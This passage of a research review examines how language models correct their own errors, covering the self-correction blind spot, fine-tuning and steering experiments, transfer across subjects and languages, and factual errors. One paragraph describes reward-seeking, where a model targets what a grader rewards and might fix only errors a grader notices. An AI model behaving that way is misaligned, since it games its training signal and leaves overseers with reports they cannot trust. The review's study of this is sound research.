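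Six of the seven models often failed to recover from the alteration, and their accuracy on GSM8K fell by 61.6 percentage points on average. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and the small Command R7B fell from 88.0% to 10.8%. Only the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 stayed close to its normal level, falling from 96.4% to 89.3%.

These results are compatible with a large blind spot. *Self-Correction Bench* also reports some own-turn correction, with the same Llama model fixing 27.5% of the GSM8K-SC errors in its own turn. The single-utterance study never placed the altered text in a user's message, so it can't show how many more errors the models would have fixed there. Its errors were probably also easier to recover from. They came partway through a solution, when the model still had work to do and a reason to look back at the problem, and some of them contradicted the question. The researchers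 warn that the alterations may have been artificially easy to spot.

### Fine-tuning on other subjects

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In five common collections of example conversations, the median example contains no correction markers, and the 95th-percentile example contains only one. In two collections of text written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170. A model trained on polished answers has seen very few in which the writer corrects a mistake partway through.

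To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 traces from one of the two reasoning collections. Tsui kept only traces of up to 1,024 tokens, which removed most of the mathematical ones because they run long. Over 98% of the remaining traces came from non-mathematical sources, while the three test sets are mainly mathematical, so the experiment also tests transfer.

| Test set | Own-turn accuracy, before → after | User-message accuracy, before → after | Blind spot, before → after |
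|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 13.6% → 61.9% | 79.7% → 67.8% | 0.829 → 0.088 |
| GSM8K-SC | 1.9% → 36.3% | 65.2% → 55.6% | 0.971 → 0.347 |
| PRM800K-SC | 2.0% → 23.2% | 18.1% → 29.5% | 0.889 → 0.212 |

The average blind spot fell by 76%. Part of that fall is an artefact of the ratio, because the model also became worse at fixing errors in a user's message on two of the three sets. If that accuracy had stayed at 65.2% on GSM8K-SC, the final blind spot there would have been 0.44. But the model's accuracy at fixing errors in its own turn rose sharply on every set. It had become more likely to use what it already knew. Better mathematics can't explain the rise on SCLI5 and GSM8K-SC, because it should have helped the model fix users' errors too.

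To test whether the corrections in the traces were responsible, Tsui fine-tuned on the same data with the corrections removed and concluded that they account for a large share of the reduction. The control was imperfect because the remaining text still included ruling out wrong options on multiple-choice questions, which is much like trying an answer and correcting it. The rest of the reduction may come from that or from learning to reason at greater length. It is also somewhat unclear how much the training and test subjects differ. The 98% figure is based on the source of each trace, so a physics calculation would count as non-mathematical.

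This success does not contradict Wu and colleagues' finding that models trained to imitate corrections missed real mistakes. Tsui gave the fine-tuned model only supplied errors, and Wu and colleagues' models also did well on those. Nobody has shown that these 5,306 traces help a model catch mistakes it made itself.

DeepSeek did something similar on a much larger scale when it fine-tuned two Llama models on about 600,000 reasoning traces. Their blind spots are on average 84.1% smaller than those of the ordinary Llama models in Tsui's comparison. One of the two, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, has almost no blind spot on the hardest set (0.005) but still has one of 0.49 on the trivial questions, where it fixes 90.6% of a user's errors and 46.2% of those in its own turn.

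A likely reason is that the model learned to recheck inside long chains of working, and a one-line reply such as "The answer is 3" doesn't look like one. Lack of knowledge can't be the reason, because the model fixes such errors when a user makes them. Other results fit this explanation. Qwen3-32B can answer with or without a reasoning phase. Over the three sets, it fixed 89.4% of errors in its own turn with the phase on and 4.5% with it off, using the same weights. In the single-utterance study, the reasoning model QwQ recovered on 66.4% of GSM8K problems when the altered opening was in its own style and on 24.0% when another model had written the opening. Models may therefore transfer the habit of checking to a new subject more easily than to a new format.

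### Role and "Wait" inside the model

If the role label suppresses correction, it should leave a trace in the model's internal state. Tsui looked for one in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B by recording each model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, at the last token of the error. Tsui then subtracted the average for errors in a user's message from the average for errors in the model's turn, and called the resulting vector the conversational-role direction.

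Tsui then shifted the model's state along this direction, towards the pattern for a user's message, while leaving the error in the model's own turn. A shift three times the average difference raised Llama's accuracy on GSM8K-SC from 1.9% to 25.8%. A shift of the same size in a random direction left accuracy at 1.9%.

The direction came from GSM8K-SC alone, so its effect on the other sets is another test of transfer. With the same push, Llama rose from 13.6% to 48.6% on the trivial questions and from 2.0% to 13.4% on PRM800K-SC. Qwen gained less, rising from 14.1% to 20.5% on PRM800K-SC. On the trivial questions, where Qwen's blind spot was already small, the push did no better than a random one. Most of these figures remain well below what the models achieve with a user's error, so the direction accounts for only part of the gap. All three sets consist mainly of mathematics and simple questions,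 so the transfer is across difficulty and wording more than across subjects.

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, more than steering did, and required no access to the model's internals. "But" and "However" helped somewhat less. Tsui found that "Wait" barely moves each model's state along the role direction, by 0.09 of the average difference for Llama and 0.01 for Qwen, which suggests that it doesn't work by making the text look like someone else's. At least two things appear to trigger a check. One depends on whose turn the error is in, and the other may rest on the many texts in which a word like "Wait" comes before a second look.

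### A mathematical account

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a formal explanation in which an error is a small disturbance in the model's internal state that grows or fades as the model keeps writing. For each step *t*, a matrix *J*ₜ describes how the state at that step responds to a change in the previous state. The product of these matrices is *F*, and its spectral radius ρ is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If ρ is below 1, applying *F* repeatedly makes a disturbance die away. Their central theorem states that a blind spot exists if and only if ρ is at least 1. They report ρ of 1.22 and 1.31 for two ordinary models with blind spots above 60%, and 0.74 and 0.81 for two reasoning models with blind spots below 10%.

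The theory does not match the experiment it is meant to explain. Its proof treats the model's own error as a disturbance that arises during generation and a user's error as fixed text in the prompt, but in *Self-Correction Bench* both errors are fixed text.

The treatment of "Wait" has a worse problem. By the theory, a marker triggers correction if its strength exceeds

(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

When ρ is 1 or more, this threshold is zero or negative, so any marker would pass, and Petrova and Vejsiu call the threshold vacuous in that range. But their theorem allows a blind spot only in that range. They reproduce the effect of "Wait" by setting ρ to 0.95, where their theorem implies there is no blind spot to correct.

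They also argue that supervised fine-tuning cannot teach a model to correct itself, but their proof covers only error-free examples, so it doesn't apply to Tsui's fine-tuning on corrections. Their measurements are hard to accept as they stand. The main results list a blind spot of 64.5% without any intervention, the same as the average in *Self-Correction Bench*, yet the rates listed for the four language models tested average about 36%. For now, the theory adds little to the experimental evidence.

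### Changing who appears to have made the claim

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They planted a wrong claim in a model's private reasoning and then asked the model to audit that reasoning. In some versions, they first repeated the claim, character for character, as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory. They tested 12 combinations of model and task with 30 problems each, using only problems on which the model had left the claim uncorrected when not asked for an audit. A response counted as a success if it explicitly called the claim wrong.

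The best label produced a significant gain in 10 of the 12 combinations, ranging from 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B never flagged the planted claim in mathematics when it appeared only in the model's reasoning, but flagged it 86.7% of the time when it also appeared as a memory entry. The best label was usually a memory entry in mathematics and a user message in logic. Presenting the claim as a tool's output had almost no effect on Llama's results in mathematics.

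Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, so the gain might have come from the repetition rather than the label. Chen and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 72B. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning added only 6.7 points, which could be chance. In a separate comparison, the model flagged 16.7% of claims with no repetition, 40.0% when the claim was repeated between meaningless tags, and 70.0% when it was repeated as a memory entry. So setting the claim apart helped, and the label added another 30 points. A general warning that the model's earlier thoughts might contain errors left the rate at 3.3%.

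Relabelling hardly changed how often the final answer was right. The models often recalculated and reached the right result without mentioning the wrong one. Tsui, by contrast, scored final answers and found a large effect of role. The likely reason for the difference is that Chen and colleagues asked every model in their main experiment to audit, which was probably enough to start a recalculation. Once a model is checking, the label seems to affect mainly whether its response identifies the error, so it matters more for retraction than for repair.

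Reasoning models had less room to improve. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B flagged 76.7% of the claims without relabelling, and relabelling did not significantly raise that rate. In a small check, DeepSeek-R1 flagged every claim in every condition.

A simple instruction can make models accept outside claims they would otherwise reject. On mathematics problems that Qwen2.5 72B had solved correctly, it adopted a wrong claim from its own reasoning about 83% of the time and the same claim from an outside source at most 3.3% of the time. When the outside claim was presented as a memory entry, adding a sentence that told the model to treat the entry as true without verifying it raised the adoption rate to 70%.

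The simplest way to present a model with its own output as if it were someone else's is to paste it into a new conversation. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 items (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, and a second review in the original session scored 21.7%. However, a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, too close to the fresh session's score to count as a difference. The paper's first version claimed that a fresh session also beat a single review, but Song dropped that claim after testing all the runs together and excluding one whose records could not be verified.

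The original-session reviews were in Korean and the fresh ones in English, so even the surviving result may be partly due to language. In its single original-session review, the model found 28.3% of the planted errors, compared with 27.1% in the fresh session. Any blind spot was too small to detect. One plausible reason is that Song's prompt directed the model to a finished document and asked for a list of faults, so the model was already checking for errors and had a specific document to examine, whereas Chen and colleagues' models had to single out one claim among several in their own reasoning.

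### Errors the model made itself

The errors discussed so far were all supplied rather than made by the models. Tsui also collected mistakes that three small models had made in mathematics and on factual questions, and put each model's mistakes into a user's message. The models fixed only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Llama 3.1 8B fixed 9.9% of its 274 errors in one mathematics collection and 10.8% of its 130 factual errors. Qwen2.5 7B fixed 6.4% of its 172 errors in the same mathematics collection and 5.3% of its 76 factual errors.

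Tsui treats these percentages as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model knew enough to catch. They cannot be used to calculate a blind spot, because the collections contain only errors that the model had left uncorrected, so its own-turn accuracy is zero by construction. A few fixes may also be luck, since a second try at a failed problem sometimes succeeds.

Small models usually can't recognise their own mistakes even when the mistakes are presented as a user's. Qwen2.5 7B fixed 57.6% of the errors in PRM800K-SC, which were genuine mistakes by another model, when they came from a user. It fixed about one in sixteen of its own mathematical errors when they were presented the same way. The two sets of problems differ, and the second contains only problems that Qwen gets wrong, but those are the problems on which self-correction has to work. Removing the two hardest sources of problems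 raised the three models' correction rates in mathematics only to between 10.5% and 12.5%.

A model's tendency to check its answers is therefore separate from the knowledge it needs to judge them, and the evidence for transfer concerns the tendency to check. Training on mostly non-mathematical corrections made Llama much more likely to recheck a mathematical answer, and there is no obvious reason why this couldn't extend to a date or a drug dose. Whether rechecking helps depends on what the model has learned about dates and drugs, and on whether it still treats its first answer as correct.

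Readiness to revise without that knowledge could even turn right answers into wrong ones. Every item in *Self-Correction Bench* starts from a wrong answer, so a model that doubted everything would not be penalised, and the large gains from "Wait", steering and fine-tuning are reported without a rate of harmful revisions. When Yang and colleagues used prompts or worked examples to change how readily models revise, models that fixed more wrong answers often spoiled some right ones too. A fair test of whether readiness transfers would also put right answers into the model's turn, in a subject absent from the training, and count how many the model keeps.

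## From mathematics to code, logic and open-ended tasks

A model that has learned to correct its mathematics might also correct itself on a logic puzzle or a question about history. In *S2R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to correct themselves on mathematics alone, then tested one of them on logic, code, general questions and science. Its scores rose on all four, and they concluded that self-correction is a general thinking skill. They may be right, but higher scores are weak evidence for that conclusion.

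### How S2R trains correction

Under S2R, a model writes a solution and then a verification that ends in a verdict. If the verdict is "incorrect", the model tries again; otherwise, it stops. Ma and colleagues taught this routine to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, by supervised fine-tuning on 3,111 examples. Each example had one to four attempts and ended with a correct one. The wrong attempts came from the model itself, and harder problems had longer examples. Like Wu and colleagues, they excluded the wrong attempts from the loss.

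For training, Ma and colleagues used verifications that check an answer without re-solving the problem. Models asked to check an answer tend to solve the problem again and compare the results. On MATH-500, re-solving accepted 91.2% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's right first answers but caught only 56.7% of its wrong ones, while checking without re-solving accepted 82.8% and caught 68.0%. The difference fits what Wu and colleagues' results suggest, that a model which repeats a calculation tends to repeat its mistake.

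Reinforcement learning on about 10,000 mathematics problems followed, with a reward of 1 for a correct last solution and −1 for a wrong one. This raised the repair rate and lowered the harmful revision rate in mathematics.

The table gives the scores outside mathematics. FOLIO tests logical deduction, and CRUXEval tests whether a model can work out what a short program does. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and MMLU-Pro STEM contains science and engineering questions.

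| Model | FOLIO | CRUXEval | StrategyQA | MMLU-Pro STEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.9 | 40.8 | 61.1 | 46.0 |
| With S2R fine-tuning | 58.1 | 48.0 | 88.7 | 49.8 |
| With S2R fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 61.6 | 50.9 | 90.8 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 61.6 | 28.0 | 81.2 | 44.7 |
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | 56.7 | 50.0 | 79.0 | 53.7 |

### Better answers or better correction?

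Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model, so it had not yet been trained to follow instructions. It started not far above chance on FOLIO, which has three possible answers, and on StrategyQA, which has two. Almost any training that taught it to work through a question and state an answer could have raised these scores. The ordinary instruction-tuned version scored 61.6 on FOLIO, the same as the S2R model.

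Instruction tuning can't fully explain S2R's results, since the instruction-tuned version did much worse than S2R on CRUXEval and somewhat worse on StrategyQA. But Eurus-2-7B-PRIME came within a point of S2R on CRUXEval and beat it on the science questions. Other researchers built that model from the same base by reinforcement learning, without S2R's correction routine, though they used more training data, so the comparison isn't even. S2R clearly beat both models only on StrategyQA.

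The timing of the gains also counts against Ma and colleagues' reading. On StrategyQA, 27.6 of the 29.7 points came from fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning made the model markedly better at correcting mathematics but added only 0.2 to 3.5 points on the four other tests. If correction had caused the gains outside mathematics, reinforcement learning should have contributed more to them. The argument isn't conclusive, because the model first learned to verify its answers during fine-tuning.

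Ma and colleagues show examples of the trained model correcting itself on general questions, so self-correction does appear outside mathematics. But they don't report repair or harmful revision rates for these four tests, so the improvement could come almost entirely from better first answers.

Results in mathematics suggest that the gain depends heavily on the starting model. S2R with the same kind of reward raised the average score on seven mathematics tests by 26.8 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 8.8 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct and 3.7 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The latter two had already been instruction-tuned.

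### Correction scored outside mathematics

Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Failures*, came closer to measuring correction itself. Their method, CIPO, adds correction practice to ordinary reinforcement learning. It puts one of the model's recent attempts into the prompt with the question and rewards the model for a right answer. Some of these attempts are already right, and the model gets an extra penalty for replacing a right answer with a wrong one. Removing that penalty lowered average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 64.4% to 57.4%, the largest drop from removing any single component.

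Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 40,000 mathematics problems, once with CIPO and once with ordinary reinforcement learning. They then tested both versions on CriticBench, which gives a model a question and a solution and scores how well the model judges whether the solution is right and corrects it. They report results for mathematics and three other kinds of task.

| Task and model | Mathematics | Common sense | Symbolic | Algorithmic |
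|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting, before training | 67.6 | 49.1 | 86.7 | 71.6 |
| Correcting, ordinary reinforcement learning | 70.7 | 48.9 | 89.8 | 72.3 |
| Correcting, CIPO | 75.4 | 48.7 | 92.7 | 74.5 |
| Judging, before training | 92.8 | 58.2 | 83.7 | 50.7 |
| Judging, ordinary reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 61.6 | 90.5 | 54.8 |
| Judging, CIPO | 94.0 | 61.7 | 90.4 | 55.9 |

Correction practice on mathematics helped slightly in some other subjects. On symbolic reasoning, the correction score rose by 6.0 points, of which 2.9 came from correction practice and the rest from ordinary reinforcement learning. Correction practice also added 2.1 points on algorithmic tasks, but nothing on common-sense questions.

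Both trained models also improved at judging, and their scores differ by about a point at most. Ren and colleagues cite the higher judging scores as evidence that CIPO builds general critical ability, but ordinary training on mathematics was enough for nearly all of that improvement. CIPO's own contribution was to make the model better at repair.

On common-sense questions, both trained models became more than 3 points better at judging solutions but no better at correcting them. A likely reason is that these questions depend on facts the model may lack, so it may detect a doubtful answer without being able to produce a better one. Symbolic and algorithmic questions, by contrast, usually contain everything needed to work out the answer again.

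These results don't show whether the model became better at correcting its own mistakes outside mathematics, because CriticBench supplies the solutions to be corrected. Each correction score also combines repairs and harmful revisions into a single number.

### Judging without repairing

Other studies isolate the step in which a model judges an answer. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to read several solutions to a problem and pick a correct one. They trained one copy on mathematics and another on code, and tested both on competition mathematics (AIME and HMMT) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench). The table shows accuracy when Qwen3-1.7B also generated the candidate solutions.

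| Selector | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.8% | 38.3% | 26.7% | 34.7% |
| Trained on mathematics | 65.0% | 54.2% | 36.3% | 36.5% |
| Trained on code | 57.1% | 44.6% | 26.3% | 36.8% |

Training on mathematics helped the model select code almost as much as training on code did. When a larger model wrote the candidate programs, the mathematics-trained selector did slightly better than the code-trained one, 53.4% to 52.7%. But both kinds of training improved results on code by only about two points or less.

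Toshniwal and colleagues describe transfer from code to mathematics as limited. The code-trained selector gained about 8 points on AIME 2024 and 6 on AIME 2025 but nothing on HMMT. The mathematics-trained selector gained roughly twice as much on the two AIME tests. They suggest that code gives a poorer training signal because a faulty program can pass an incomplete set of tests, whereas a final answer in mathematics is easier to mark.

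The mathematics-trained selector probably learned to do more than pick the most common answer. It scored 36.3% on HMMT, compared with 25.0% for majority voting, and voting isn't possible for programs that all differ in wording. But selection is easier than self-correction in one respect. The training sets always contained a correct solution, so the model never had to conclude that every candidate was wrong.

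*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found that training can make models worse at checking their own work. The study started from one fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model and used reinforcement learning to train separate copies on mathematics, code, science, instruction following and tool use, plus another copy on all five together. Each model then judged its own answers on four tests, seeing either the final answer alone or the full reasoning. The scores below are for judging with the full reasoning.

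| Training | Mathematics | Instructions | Code | Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 91.8 | 72.3 | 95.7 | 73.4 | 83.3 |
| Mathematics | 93.8 | 64.2 | 93.7 | 56.2 | 77.0 |
| Tool use | 95.3 | 88.5 | 99.4 | 81.1 | 91.1 |
| All five | 86.2 | 27.5 | 76.1 | 42.6 | 58.1 |

The mathematics-trained model became slightly better at checking mathematics and worse at checking everything else, most of all science. Its problem-solving skill still transferred to science, where its accuracy on the same questions rose from 42.7% to 58.5%. When the model saw only its final answers, its average checking score rose from 71.8 to 76.8, so checking declined only when it read through its own reasoning.

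Each model judged different answers, so these scores do not cleanly measure checking skill. A model that makes fewer mistakes may make ones that are harder to spot. But that can hardly explain the score of 27.5 for instruction following. The model trained on all five subjects followed the instructions in 93.5% of cases. If the score is the share of correct verdicts, approving every answer would have scored about 93, so the model must have rejected many correct answers. A model that revised its answers based on such verdicts would risk spoiling many correct ones.

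Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, show how much more reliable error detection can be than repair. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict whether Gemma 2 2B would get a three-digit addition wrong. The probes were right more than 90% of the time and, with no further training, about 85% of the time on the steps of word problems that required only addition.

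Sun and colleagues then used a probe to trigger correction. It flagged 200 of 685 steps, and 178 of the flagged steps were wrong. They told the model that each flagged step looked suspicious and had it calculate the step again. The model fixed 11.8% of the wrong steps, about 21, and left all 22 correct ones unchanged. When given a more forceful message, it fixed fewer wrong steps and made one correct step wrong.

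The probes, not the model, detected the errors, and both settings involved addition, so this is transfer to a new context more than to a new kind of reasoning. Still, even when the model gave the wrong answer, other probes could usually read the first digit of the correct sum from its activations, but a reliable warning was not enough to make the model use this information.

### The same mathematics in Korean

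Changing the language leaves the mathematics the same, so any drop in correction must come from something other than the subject. In *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted models to revise students' wrong solutions in English and in Korean. Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer 67.8% of the time in English and 34.7% in Korean. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 73.4% and 39.3%.

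They traced part of the problem to the early layers, where these models seem to convert Korean into something close to their internal representation of English. Switching off 100 of the neurons most important for handling Korean in Llama's early layers cut its success rate from 34.7% to 8.8%, while switching off 100 random neurons made almost no difference.

Kim, Lee and colleagues then compared two ways of training correction in Korean. One used reinforcement learning alone. The other first tuned the Korean-related neurons on worked corrections that began in English, moved through a mix of both languages and ended in Korean. For each test, they gave the trained model 100 problems it had failed, along with the wrong solutions, and counted how many it corrected.

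| Model | Korean GSM8K, reinforcement learning alone | With tuning first | Korean MATH, reinforcement learning alone | With tuning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 60% | 6% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7% | 53% | 10% | 70% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2% | 4% | 29% | 68% |

Tuning the Korean-related neurons trained correction and Korean together, so the large gains don't show which mattered more. The correction examples were not enough by themselves, since fine-tuning Llama on them with LoRA, a standard method, left its success rate at revising the students' solutions almost unchanged, at 35.1%. Tuning the Korean-related neurons on the same examples raised it to 43.2%. A control that tuned those neurons on ordinary Korean mathematics would separate the two effects.

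Every problem in the table began with a wrong solution, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the models would have made correct solutions wrong. Qwen3 8B's low score on GSM8K may also reflect how it was counted. Kim, Lee and colleagues suggest that the model can solve most of these problems directly, without showing a revision.

The ability to correct didn't carry over to a new form of the same task, just as the DeepSeek model rechecked long reasoning but not one-line answers. A new subject may also change the form of the task, in addition to requiring new knowledge.

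### Tasks with no clear check

Unlike problems in mathematics, code and logic, many requests have no definite right answer, even when they come with strict rules. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) had eight models write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test of short trick questions. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. A valid new question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy a published question.

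In 64 sessions, the models produced 256 questions, of which 59 were valid. Weatherhead and colleagues then told each model which of its questions had failed, had it explain why and write advice for itself, and had it try again. They also included a plain retry without advice. The average share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%.

Of 567 second attempts that failed, 484 (85.4%) repeated the original type of failure. This percentage excludes the retries that succeeded, which were more than a quarter of the total. A few types of failure were so common that 74.7% would have matched by chance. The observed rate was about 11 points higher, enough to show that the models often failed to use their own diagnosis.

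A plain retry worked about as well as two of the three kinds of advice, which suggests that much of the improvement came from trying again. In one session, OpenAI's o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads, wrongly reasoned that it was not on the test, and then chose it again after reflecting.

Five of the eight models were reasoning models, which tend to recheck their work, but they gained no more than the others. Averaging the results for each model gives a gain of about 22 points for both groups. All eight date from early 2025, and none had special training for this task. The scores are also somewhat uncertain, because three language models did the judging and agreed only moderately with human markers.

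The amount of freedom in the task mattered more than the type of model. Reflection raised the share of valid questions by 31 percentage points when the models could look for existing trick questions, compared with 11 when they had to invent new ones.

Stav and colleagues tested the same idea on a wider range of tasks. They had two language models rate each part of a broad reasoning benchmark for how easy its answers were to check. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the gains from revision, where 1 would mean identical orderings. The gains correlated less strongly, at 0.54, with how much reasoning a task required. Tasks that scored low on both, such as recommending a film, showed almost no gain or a loss.

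Revision also spoiled fewer right answers when answers were easy to check. On the logic puzzles that are trivial to check, it turned a right answer into a wrong one on at most 2.1% of problems for any model, compared with up to 13.25% on the other reasoning tests. In the word game Codenames, where players give one-word clues and no clue is simply correct, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved at the same game, so the lack of a clear check can lead to over-revision but doesn't always.

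Stav and colleagues prompted their models to correct themselves instead of training them to, but their results fit the pattern in the training studies. Correction transfers best where the model has an easy way to check an answer or work it out again. It can get new evidence about its answer by substituting values into a logic formula, tracing a program on an example, or recounting the objects in a puzzle. Rereading a claim about who directed a film doesn't provide such evidence, because the model relies on the same memory that produced the claim.

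An easy check doesn't ensure that a model will correct its errors. Adding two three-digit numbers again is about as easy as a check can be, yet Gemma repaired few of the sums it got wrong. It is also unclear whether a check is always necessary, because S2R's largest gain was on StrategyQA, where the answers depend partly on facts. Repair rates on StrategyQA would show whether correction contributed to that gain.

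### Would more varied training help?

If correction learned on mathematics is tied to the kinds of check that mathematics allows, training on more subjects is an obvious remedy. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect some benefit. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

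Checking one's work could be such a strategy, because testing an answer before giving it might earn reward in both algebra and coding, unlike a trick that works only in algebra. But the prediction applies to any behaviour that earns reward widely, including behaviour that developers don't want. The main example is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the scoring rule will reward and aims for that. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, leads to the same hypothesis about reward-seeking. In that model, enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominant even when it is very rare at first. A model trained this way might learn to correct only the errors that a grader would notice.

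*To Mix or To Merge* shows that training on varied subjects isn't enough to make a model good at checking its work. The model trained on all five subjects was among the best at solving problems in most of them but by far the worst at judging its own reasoning. This doesn't contradict the prediction, because the training rewarded good answers and never required the model to judge them. If a model can earn the reward by getting better at answering, training doesn't particularly favor careful checking.

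Training on tool use was the only kind that improved checking in every subject. The paper's explanation is that a model using tools has to read the result of each call and adjust its next step, so checking is part of earning the reward. This is plausible but untested. Tool-use training also differs from the other kinds in its data and task length, which could also explain the improvement.

Another option is to reward verdicts directly. Ma and colleagues tried this in mathematics with a version of S2R that rewards each verification for reaching the correct verdict. This improved verdict accuracy more than rewarding final answers did, but the final answers were usually slightly worse. To find out whether training on varied subjects helps when correct verdicts are rewarded, an experiment could apply this reward to several subjects at once, then test repair and harmful revision on a subject left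 out of training.

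## Factual errors and the model's belief in its own answer

When asked to name a politician born in New York City, a model may answer "Hillary Clinton", who represented New York in the Senate but was born in Chicago. The model has to remember a birthplace rather than work it out like a sum, so whatever linked Clinton with New York the first time may do so again when the model checks its answer.

The model sometimes has the knowledge to correct the error. If the user opens a new conversation and asks where Hillary Clinton was born, the same model may correctly answer Chicago, since recalling one fact about a named person is easier than finding a person who meets two conditions.

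*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) found that the difference between calculations and facts blocks transfer. Its method rewrites a model's justifications to make mistakes easier to verify, and it worked consistently in mathematics but not on factual questions. A faulty calculation often contradicts itself somewhere, but a false claim about a birthplace can be consistent with everything around it. The method began to work on both factual test sets once another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each claim.

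### Does reasoning training make models more accurate about facts?

If rechecking their work helped reasoning models with facts, they should make fewer factual errors than the models they came from. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared twelve such pairs of models in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*. They used TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and SimpleQA, whose makers picked questions that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. The models had to answer from memory. The table shows six of the pairs.

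| Training | Models | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
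| Fine-tuning only | Llama 3.1 8B → DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| Fine-tuning only | Llama 3.3 70B → DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

All four models that had both stages of training improved on both tests, by 0.6 to 4.7 points. Most of the others got worse. The smaller distilled Llama lost 16 points on TriviaQA, although it is one of the two models whose blind spots shrank so much in Tsui's comparison.

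Yao and colleagues compared models released by others, so the pairs differ in much more than their stages of training. Some of the losses also come from models that never finished their reasoning. Repeating the same flawed thought accounted for 14.7% of the wrong TriviaQA answers from DeepMath-Zero, which had reinforcement learning only, compared with 5.8% for GLM-4-Z1-32B. When asked about a line in a television series, DeepMath-Zero kept restating an invented quotation and never answered.

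*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion from an overlapping set of models, including DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. On three benchmarks, models hallucinated far more after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long reasoning. That study counted untruthful answers and false judgments, while Yao and colleagues counted correct answers. Both counts can rise if a model guesses where it used to decline to answer, and there is some evidence that this happens. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey that treats the dispute as unresolved, cites work in which reinforcement learning made models less likely to abstain, even on questions that have no answer.

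When reasoning raises factual accuracy, self-correction may contribute little to the gain. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on and off. On a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, accuracy was 20.6% with reasoning off and about 28% with it on. When they replaced the reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, accuracy was 26.2%. On a second set of questions, the three figures were 45.7%, 56.9% and 55.4%. Extra computation before the answer was therefore enough to produce most of the gain on a single attempt, without any checking.

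Gekhman and colleagues attribute the rest to related facts that the model recalls while reasoning. With reasoning off, the model named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal, but with reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and got the tenth right. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) likewise argues that thinking mainly helps a model recall facts it has already stored. This is encouraging for the Clinton question, since a model can recall a fact on a second look that it missed on the first.

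### Can reflection entrench a false fact?

Recalling facts while reasoning is risky because some of them will be false. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in 100 reasoning traces per question. On the SimpleQA questions, 41.4% of traces with only true facts ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. On the other question set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of these gaps exists because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers. Among traces for the same question, the gap was smaller but still present.

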